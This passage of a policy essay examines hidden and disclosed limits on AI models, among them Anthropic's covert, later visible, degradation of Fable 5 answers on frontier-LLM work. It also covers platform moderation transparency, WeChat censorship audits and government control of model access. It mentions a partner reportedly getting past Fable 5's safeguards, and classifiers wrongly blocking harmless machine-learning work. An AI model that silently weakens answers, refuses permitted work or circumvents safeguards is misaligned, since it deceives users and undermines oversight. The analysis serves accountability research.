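Even so, the general disclosure let critics argue about the exact wording and journalists question the company, and bad publicity gave Anthropic a reason to answer them. This public pressure worked within two days, without a regulator and without anyone having to detect the safeguard in use.

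Without the card, outsiders would have found the limit much harder to discover. The weakened answers would have looked like ordinary failures on difficult technical questions. Fable 5 had never been publicly available without the limit, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with. Partners with access to Mythos 5 might have compared the two models, if Mythos lacked the limit, but Anthropic had picked those partners to defend critical software, not to audit its products. Anyone else would have needed many matched questions on a few specialised subjects, and some reason to choose those subjects.

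Users do notice broader changes. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's quiet changes to its Claude Code programming tool had made it worse. In July, when Fable 5 returned after a suspension, many users noticed a real change but misread its cause, believing that the model itself had deteriorated. The weights were the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. An outside benchmark run took a day to establish this. The testers had an easier job than they would have had in June, because they were looking for a switch to a different, known model on a whole class of hard tasks.

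An employee could also have leaked the rule. Without a leak, a careful company could probably have kept a limit of this size hidden for a long time. Anthropic drew the criticism by disclosing the limit, and a provider that had said nothing might have escaped it, which gives companies a reason to stay silent.

### The safeguard in later models

Anthropic has since adjusted its visible safeguards in public. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Visible fallback also makes it easier to measure how much a safeguard lowers performance. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it listed the model in the same benchmark table as Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights. paddo noted a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A footnote attributed the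 gap to cyber safeguards, which had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The limit on frontier development remained, but became less prominent in the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has no section on novel safeguards, and its introduction gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. The company's help page, however, lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the triggers for fallback in Fable 5 and 5.1, and its examples now include kernel development (writing low-level programs that run on AI chips).

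In the API, a blocked request of this kind returns the category "frontier_llm", and Anthropic warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. Customers pay for these refusals, as they do for those in biology. Anthropic justifies the charge partly by saying that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest in the biology, distillation and frontier development categories. If so, the extra errors it warned of in June did not remain a large problem compared with those of its other safeguards, though this ranking doesn't show the actual rates.

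Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again distinguishes Fable from Mythos by its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, mainly in those two areas. The evidence on frontier development is less direct. The API category and the June promise of a notice "every time it happens" suggest that Fable 5.2 uses visible fallback for this work too. Customers can confirm that by sending requests that trigger the classifier, but a notice on some requests doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 answers all the others at full strength.

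## What does content moderation show about rules enforced by software?

Social media companies limited users in hidden ways long before chatbots became popular. Large platforms publish rules about what people may post, but software makes many of the decisions, and users whose posts disappear or stop reaching readers often cannot tell why. Journalists, researchers and regulators have spent more than a decade trying to uncover the rules that platforms actually apply. Some of their methods would also work on chatbots.

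### From a written standard to a deleted post

A platform's public standards might ban credible threats of violence. Thousands of moderators could not apply that phrase consistently, so the company gives them internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and examples. In 2017 the Guardian published leaked manuals in which Facebook told its moderators to delete "Someone shoot Trump", because Trump was a head of state, but to leave up "I hope someone kills you", which it considered too generic to be credible. Few readers of the public standard would have guessed these instructions, and Facebook could have reversed either one without changing the standard.

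Moderators cannot read every post, so platforms use classifiers to score posts, and a platform can set several thresholds for the same score. It might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a moderator, and show those between 0.6 and 0.8 to fewer people. If half the moderators are on holiday, the platform may lower the deletion threshold to 0.9 to shorten the queue. The software then deletes posts that a moderator would have approved a week earlier, even though the platform hasn't changed its written policy.

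Platforms use matching to find material that somebody has already judged. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, finds known images of child sexual abuse by computing a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Companies in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism share fingerprints of terrorist material in a common database, so one company can find a video that another has flagged. Each member decides what to do about a match, but a member that deletes matches automatically is enforcing another company's judgement, perhaps about a video its own staff have never seen. The fingerprints don't reveal the pictures, so even an outsider who obtained the list could not work out the rule from it.

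A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Companies call this reduced distribution or demotion, and users call it shadow banning when the platform doesn't tell them. The author still sees the post in its usual place. A fall in views might make them suspicious, but they cannot know how many people would otherwise have seen it. Secret demotion is the moderation tool closest to the covert degradation that Anthropic first built into Fable 5.

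### How platform rules became public

Leaks were likely because a company with thousands of moderators, many of them working for contractors, has to write its rules down and hand them out. In April 2018, less than a year after the Guardian's report, Facebook published the guidelines its moderators used and announced that users would be able to appeal against the removal of individual posts. Outsiders could now compare a decision with the rule the moderator was supposed to follow, but they still could not see the thresholds, the fingerprint lists or the ranking settings.

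The next month, a group of academics and civil liberties organisations issued the Santa Clara Principles. Under these voluntary principles, platforms would publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended, tell each affected user the reason, and offer an appeal.

The European Union turned similar demands into law with the Digital Services Act of 2022. A platform that restricts a user's post or account must send the user a statement of reasons, a notice of what it restricted and under which rule. The duty covers demotion as well as removal. Platforms must also submit their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), earlier transparency efforts gave only totals covering six months or more, so outsiders had little information about individual decisions. *Content Moderation on Social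 Media in the EU* (2023) describes the database's fields, which include the type of restriction, whether the platform considered the content illegal or only against its own terms, and how much of the decision was automated.

The largest services must also assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for a breach (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

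### What the European database contains

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. X, formerly Twitter, submitted the least plausible ones. It classified everything it restricted as illegal, whereas almost every other platform attributed more than 99% of its restrictions to breaches of its own terms. X also labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. It reported no use of automation and dated every decision to the day the user created the content.

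Other platforms' statements were more believable, but their category and keyword fields were often too vague to identify a particular rule. Five of the eight platforms most often chose the category "scope of platform service", which covers anything from nudity to language requirements. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, and the keyword was always "other".

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports. Meta reported that it had automatically removed 46.7 million items from Facebook during part of 2023, about 94% of the total. Yet Facebook marked no statement in the database as a fully automated decision. The two sources are consistent only if Facebook recorded fully automated decisions as partly automated ones, in which case the database cannot show whether a person was involved.

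The problems persisted in 2024. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the same platforms between March and October that year to see whether moderation changed around the June European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful change, but could not tell whether the platforms had made no adjustments or the structure of the database had masked them. For example, TikTok suspended accounts en masse on 10 May, but its statements were too generic to show why. X still reported a delay of exactly zero between publication and moderation.

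The database would have gaps even if platforms reported more carefully. It records the posts that platforms restricted but not the similar posts they left alone, so researchers cannot use it to determine a platform's threshold for restricting posts. It also relies on self-reporting, so a platform that demotes a post without reporting it creates no entry. Trujillo and colleagues cite work by Leerssen, who found a strong tension between this kind of moderation and the transparency that the Act requires.

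### Researcher access and enforcement in 2026

Researchers who can collect posts directly do not have to rely on the platforms' own statements. The Act gives them a right to data, but *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes platforms' responses as typically slow and vague, and the available data as poorly documented. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerns access to public data, which is easier to provide than internal data. Vetted researchers can also apply for internal data, which might include thresholds, but the detailed rules for applying took effect only in October 2025.

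The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the transparency rules, and X has had to promise changes. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages automatically). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, although the Board for Digital Services, which advises it, had judged the overall plan insufficient because of its audit measures. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government has announced it will support him.

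The Commission also pressed Meta over appeals. Its preliminary objection, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, was that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed with a decision or submit evidence. On 30 November 2026, four years after the Act, the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box to explain why the decision was wrong and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to add these features.

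Some of what platforms do publish is obscure in the way Blackstone complained of. The yearly risk assessments and audits are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press, a news site, built a tool that lets AI assistants search them (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### An experiment on Chinese censorship

Researchers who study censorship in China cannot count on the rules being disclosed, so some have run experiments. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, tested whether censors targeted criticism of the government or posts about events that could bring people onto the streets. Earlier studies had collected published posts and checked which later disappeared. That method misses any post that software stops before publication.

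The team opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including the top three microblogs and blogging sites that carried 87% of China's blog posts. In three rounds between April and July 2013, it submitted 1,200 different posts, all written by hand. Some were about protests, such as one in the village of Panxu over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about topics that didn't involve protest, such as a new anti-corruption policy. In the basic design, each account submitted one post of each kind, one supporting the government and the other criticising it. The team randomised the pairing, the order and the events. It used the same keywords and writers across the conditions, so that neither could explain a difference in treatment. It then checked from computers inside and outside China which posts had appeared and which stayed up.

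Censors blocked or removed posts about protests more often than posts about other events, by about 20 to 40 percentage points depending on the protest. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference. The same was true in a separate set of 82,280 real posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed bun shop. Censors removed 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a gap within the margin of error.

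The software followed a different pattern from the human censors. Sixty-six of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for review. Overall, 40% of the team's submissions were held, and 63% of those never appeared. But the software was poor at identifying posts about protests, and if anything it held slightly more posts that supported the government, seemingly because it relied on crude keyword matching. For example, posts that praised the anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts that attacked it. The human censors later corrected most of these errors.

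To see how the software works for a site's owner, the team set up its own site inside China, closed to the public, and installed a popular forum program. Automated review was off by default. The owner could switch it on for particular keywords, users or internet addresses, and could decide whether users would see that a post was under review. The supplier's support staff readily explained how to censor as part of their normal customer service. They recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The team used that ratio to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

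The site also let the team check its inferences against an actual keyword list, which auditors of hidden rules seldom get to do. The team had estimated which keywords triggered review by looking for words that were common in held posts and rare in the others. A software provider offered its clients a keyword list dated April 2013, and it included every keyword the team had found for events before that date.

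The experiment could not, however, show who made the rule about protests. King and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether officials had designed it or it was "merely an emergent pattern" in the work of very many people. Staff at the sites were unsure what the government required. The team suggested that this uncertainty may sometimes be deliberate, because people keep further from a vague limit than from a clear one.

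### WeChat's silent filter

Most sites in that experiment told users when a post had gone into review. In 2013 WeChat, China's dominant chat app, also warned users that a message had broken local laws, regulations or policies. But Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) documents that by June 2016, WeChat blocked messages without notifying the sender or the receiver. They could have discovered the block only by comparing their chat logs.

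Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested WeChat's filter with 26,821 keywords. WeChat filtered messages on its own servers, so the researchers had to guess what it might block. They took the keywords from other apps used in China, which stored their blocklists inside the app, where researchers could extract them. They then set up a group chat with two accounts registered to Chinese phone numbers, one to a Canadian number and one to an American number. A Chinese account sent the keywords to the group, at first several hundred at a time. When a batch failed to arrive, the researchers split it in half and kept halving until they found what had triggered the filter.

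In tests of a list of terms in WeChat group chats, 174 entries triggered blocking, and 79 of these were combinations of terms. "Six four" (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre), "student" and "democracy movement" each got through alone, but WeChat blocked any message that contained all three. It even blocked a message in which the writer mentioned having a birthday on 4 June, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements. In one-to-one chats, WeChat blocked only two terms from the same list, both of them ways of writing "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious group, and two months later both got through.

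The filter applied to anyone who had registered with a mainland Chinese number, even if they later moved abroad and linked a foreign number. A researcher in Toronto with a Canadian account would never have encountered it.

The figure of 174 is a minimum, because the researchers could find only the blocked words they thought to test. The list also kept changing. In August 2016 WeChat blocked a combination of words about protests in the city of Lianyungang, but by November it had stopped blocking that combination. When WeChat did give a reason for censorship, users could not rely on it. A notice on censored public posts said that several people had reported the content, but Citizen Lab doubted that users had reported all of these posts after one of its analysts read hundreds of them.

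In early 2020 Citizen Lab tested whether WeChat blocked words from news stories about the coronavirus, using one Chinese and two Canadian accounts. If a message reached the second Canadian account but not the Chinese one, the researchers knew that the filter, not a bad connection, had stopped it. They found at least 500 blocked word combinations, according to BuzzFeed News' *China’s Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*. As in the 2013 experiment, the source of the rule remained unclear. The South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* notes that WeChat may have been following government orders or blocking too much on its own initiative to avoid a reprimand.

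Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) showed that WeChat was analysing documents and images sent entirely between accounts registered outside China. If WeChat judged a file sensitive, it added the file's digital signature to a blacklist, and users with Chinese accounts could then no longer send or receive that file, as the South China Morning Post explained. Users abroad could not have noticed that they were helping to build this filter, because it never acted on their own messages. Citizen Lab questioned the company but got no clear explanation, according to the University of Toronto's Munk School.

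### What carries over to chatbots

Auditors can test chatbots by changing one thing at a time, as studies of content moderation have done. King and colleagues changed the subject of a post but kept its keywords and writers the same, and Citizen Lab changed the account but kept the message the same. An auditor could send a chatbot the same toxicology question from a new account and an old one.

The Chinese studies also show how such an audit could go wrong. WeChat blocked combinations of words that were harmless separately, so an auditor who asks short questions one at a time may miss a filter that checks the whole conversation. In the 2013 experiment, software and human censors followed different patterns. A chatbot's classifier and the model behind it may differ just as much, and an auditor who counts their refusals together could describe a rule that neither applies.

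The biggest difference from content moderation is that a chatbot's weakened answer may leave no trace, unlike a deleted post. Researchers who submit a post know exactly what should appear, so its absence is evidence of removal. A chatbot's answer has no original to check it against, and the model may word it differently each time. Outright refusals are about as easy to spot as deleted posts, but to detect weakened answers, auditors need something to compare them with, such as answers from other providers' models (baseline models).

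Posts also have an audience, so friends may ask where a post went, and strangers may have saved a copy. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person asked because they didn't already know the subject.

European law covers chatbots only partly. Peers reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. This brings duties on risk assessment, audits and researchers' access to data. But statements of reasons are for restrictions on content that users have supplied, and do not clearly cover an answer that a provider's own model has weakened. A right to be told about weakened answers may therefore have to come from laws written for AI.

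The six questions about accountability have different answers for a removed post, a demoted post and a blocked WeChat message. WeChat told its users the least, yet outsiders learned much about its filter because they could see whether a message arrived. Europeans have a legal right to be told when their posts are demoted, but outsiders will have difficulty detecting a platform that doesn't tell them.

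| Question | Removed post on a large platform in the EU | Demoted post on a large platform in the EU | Blocked WeChat group message, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule written down anywhere? | Yes, in public standards and internal guidelines | Partly, since much depends on ranking settings | Yes, as filtering rules on WeChat's servers |
| Has the provider published it? | Mostly, but not the thresholds or fingerprint lists | In outline at best | No |
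| Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied? | The law requires it | The law requires it, but a silent platform is hard to catch | No |
| Does that person get a reason? | Yes, though often a vague one | Yes, if the platform admits the demotion | No |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, with improvements due at Meta | Yes, for those who know about the demotion | Not in practice, since users don't know about the block |
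| Can an outsider test the rule? | Yes, because the post visibly disappears | With difficulty, because nobody knows its normal reach | Yes, for the words they think to try |

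## Who decides who may use the strongest models, and by what rules?

Moderation software acts on posts that people have already written, but an AI provider can act earlier by deciding whether someone may use a model at all. Providers used to make that decision more or less alone, but in 2026 the US government began to take part in it for the strongest models. Companies and officials both publish some general rules, though their reasons for accepting one customer and refusing another are much harder to find out.

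### How a term of service becomes enforcement

A company that uses a model through an API agrees to the provider's terms of service and usage policy. In Lessig's scheme, these rules are closer to law than to code, but the provider also runs the access layer, so it can enforce them without a court.

AI companies can start enforcing access rules by checking who their users are. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with an official identity document before using some of its models through the API. It asks for more information when a model is more dangerous. Applicants for GPT-5.5 Cyber, a tool OpenAI announced in April 2026 for finding and exploiting software flaws, had to submit credentials and describe their planned use, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026).

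Providers also publish lists of the countries they serve and block connections from elsewhere. An internet address doesn't reliably show who a customer is, so in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Filters can't determine a company's ownership from its requests, so someone has to investigate each case.

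Rate limits cap how many requests, or how much text, a customer may send per minute. They are mostly used to share out scarce computing power. Providers publish their standard limits, but they can also set a separate limit for one customer. A low enough limit has the same effect as a ban, because an app with a million users cannot run on ten requests a minute.

A provider can suspend a customer's account. If a security firm loses its account for breaking a published ban on writing malware, it can read the ban but may never learn which requests led to the suspension, whether a person looked at them, or whether a competitor that used the model the same way kept its account.

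The main providers offer appeals. By 2025, OpenAI's terms allowed suspended users to appeal through its support team, Anthropic had an online form, and Google let people contest the disabling of an account. Each company hears appeals against its own decisions, and a user who doesn't know what triggered a suspension has little basis for an appeal. These procedures are for people who have lost an account, and they don't help a company that never got access or one that a provider drops for business reasons.

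### Windsurf loses its supply

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets users choose among models from several providers. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic had also given it no direct access to Claude 4, which had come out two weeks earlier.

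Nobody accused Windsurf of breaking the usage policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told a conference that week that computing power was short and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". These are ordinary business reasons, but a developer who read Anthropic's usage policy would not have learned that they could lose most of their supply because of a reported takeover. The takeover fell through in July.

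A supplier can usually choose its customers, and Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity through other companies and steer users towards Google's Gemini. The harm would have been greater if Claude had been the only model good enough for the job. In 2026 Anthropic released a model that, at least in the company's own view, had no adequate substitute.

### Access by invitation

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It offered the model by invitation to some 50 vetted partners, as political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) recounts in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the plan was to let key institutions prepare before anyone else got such a model. In June, Mythos 5 went to the members of the same partner programme, Glasswing.

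Companies have less to contest when access is by invitation than when they can apply for it. A company that applies for GPT-5.5 Cyber and fails knows that OpenAI turned it down. A maker of hospital software that Anthropic never invited has no decision to appeal and may not know that anyone considered it. The choice still affects that company, because Anthropic's partners can use the model to find flaws in their own products months before the hospital software maker can.

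Anthropic published a reasonable purpose for the programme, but outsiders could not check whether its selection of participants served that purpose. A bank that was also a large customer and a volunteer project that maintained widely used software might both have had a claim to early access, and only Anthropic could compare them.

### The order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies a role in such choices. Section 3 contains three provisions on the release of advanced models.

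The first requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The order next directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. It can also help the government choose those partners.

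The last provision is a disclaimer. Nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence or advance clearance for a new model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on it, as it normally could on a federal standard. Formally, this matters less because developers may still sell a model that crosses the threshold. But the firm also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expectations once most of an industry has joined, and here that took less than a month.

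### Ninety minutes' notice

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed to make the government release its AI rules.

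The rule in the letter was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. An access layer can enforce only the distinctions it can make, and this one did not record citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to evaluate whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, the next order of this kind could be narrower, but providers would know more about all their users.

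The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) judged that the department was probably relying on export control law, which lets it require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without consulting the public. The department had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but its reach uncertain. A model's weights are fairly clearly "technology" that a company could export, but it is much less clear that a person abroad who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

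The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable 5's safeguards, making it usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same minor flaws. It complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Outsiders had seen neither the letter nor the demonstration, so they could not tell whether the danger was serious enough to justify the government's response.

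The department first restored Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy notes that the government has never published who those partners were or how it picked them. Anthropic had chosen its own partners in April. By late June, officials were making some of the choices, and they explained them no more than Anthropic had.

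While the controls were still in place, federal agencies that had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models asked the company not to release them publicly. OpenAI first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI complied, but it argued in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The government dropped the restrictions in early July after a Commerce Department centre tested the models, as Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

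No public order required OpenAI to do any of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced the limited release, called the supposedly voluntary programme a licensing regime in practice. That is a fair description of how it worked in June, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor's best model disappear within hours and had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

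### A rulebook that companies have to remember

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline in early August, but the White House then declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official conceded this to Axios, but said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

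The next day, officials went through the framework with a small group of companies. Citing people briefed on the meetings, Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. During the government's 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.

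The White House showed a few companies the final version of its AI framework but did not let them keep, scan or photograph it, so they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The companies had commented on an earlier draft. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies that "you know what I mean". Unlike Fuller's King Rex, who failed to show his subjects the law, the White House let some companies read the rules, but if two companies remember a clause differently, they have no text to settle the matter.

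Companies that were not invited are worse off. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would favour the large firms that had helped to shape it. The exemption for open models spares their makers a review, but some of them worried that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. They had no way to earn the same approval or even to find out what it required.

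Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued that undisclosed rules prevent the usual means of accountability from working. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify, and a company refused access cannot know why. In Bovens's terms, the forums exist but have nothing to examine. Protect Democracy is a party to the case. The framework may be sensible, but no outsider can currently show that it is.

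The lawsuit led the government to release 132 pages of records by 15 September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who discusses them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups had written to Trump asking him to publish the framework itself. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

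### Where was the Pentagon's limit?

In the same year, the government fought Anthropic over limits the company had put on the government's use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

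In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this language, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from a later court opinion.

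The dispute is easier to understand if we know whether the limit was in a usage policy, a contract or a technical control. The provider writes its usage policy and can tighten or relax it for all its customers. A contract binds both sides until they agree to change it, but it doesn't physically prevent a breach. A department that broke Anthropic's prohibition on surveillance would have faced termination of the contract or a lawsuit only if Anthropic had found out. A technical control, such as a filter or a trained refusal, works immediately and without a judge.

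Hegseth's demand concerned the contract. Deleting the two prohibitions would have left the law as the only written limit, but it would not have changed the model. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain targeting tasks, Claude could have kept refusing them after the contract changed. Anthropic could also have kept every contract term it wanted and still had no means of stopping a use that Claude did not refuse.

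The military has reason to care about who controls a model as well as about the wording of the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department by citing the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious concern for an army because a commander can plan around a written restriction, but not around a model that might stop carrying out requests during an operation.

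This reasoning also applies to companies other than Anthropic, because any company that can update a model could change how it behaves, even if it accepted the "any lawful use" term. The more direct remedy is for the government to hold the weights itself, as Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, so that a vendor cannot withdraw the model by changing its API policy. The government would still have to test what the developer had trained the model to do.

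### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to block the other in April.

The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin set aside the California designation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

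Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The department can keep Claude out because it needs only one valid designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

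The litigation also exposed a gap between the rule that officials announced and the one their lawyers defended. As Lin described it, the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told her court contractors could go on using Claude for other federal or commercial work. A contractor that believed the announcement would have given up far more than the rule defended in court required.

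### Is the architecture a constitution?

Stanger concludes from cases like these that the architecture of AI systems functions as a constitution, although nobody has ratified it. A constitution settles who holds power and what everyone else can do about it. The leading AI companies train the models, own the infrastructure that runs them and rewrite the rules of access whenever they like. Users have no say in those rules. They also find it hard to leave, because switching to a competitor means losing the months of conversations and corrections that make a system useful to them. In Stanger's view, good intentions don't change this arrangement, since the structure will outlast the people who now run it.

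Stanger goes further than Lessig's claim that code regulates behaviour by asking who gets to write the code and whether anyone can overrule them. One of her examples is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. A company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. A provider that hears appeals against its own suspensions has the same weakness.

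Stanger wants AI systems to meet four conditions. Users should have to prove their identity to use dangerous capabilities but not ordinary ones. Operators should be able to prove what their machines are running without seeing what users do on them. Local institutions such as public libraries should run their own systems, so that no single company controls everything. Users should also be able to move their data between providers.

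The argument's diagnosis is stronger than its remedies. Many people already use several chatbots, so "no exit" overstates how trapped an ordinary user is. The phrase fits the strongest models much better, but the proposed right to move one's data would help little there, because a company outside the Mythos programme had no comparable model to switch to. Stanger also proposes a federation of libraries, starting with 100 to 150 institutions at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. It could give communities control over modest local systems, but not over who gets access to the next model like Mythos.

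### The case for selective access and confidential tests

The obvious reply to Stanger is that some capabilities are too dangerous to offer to everyone at once. Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by California Insider. The same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. A provider cannot easily remove one skill and keep the other, so it has to choose who may use the model. If defenders get it first, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

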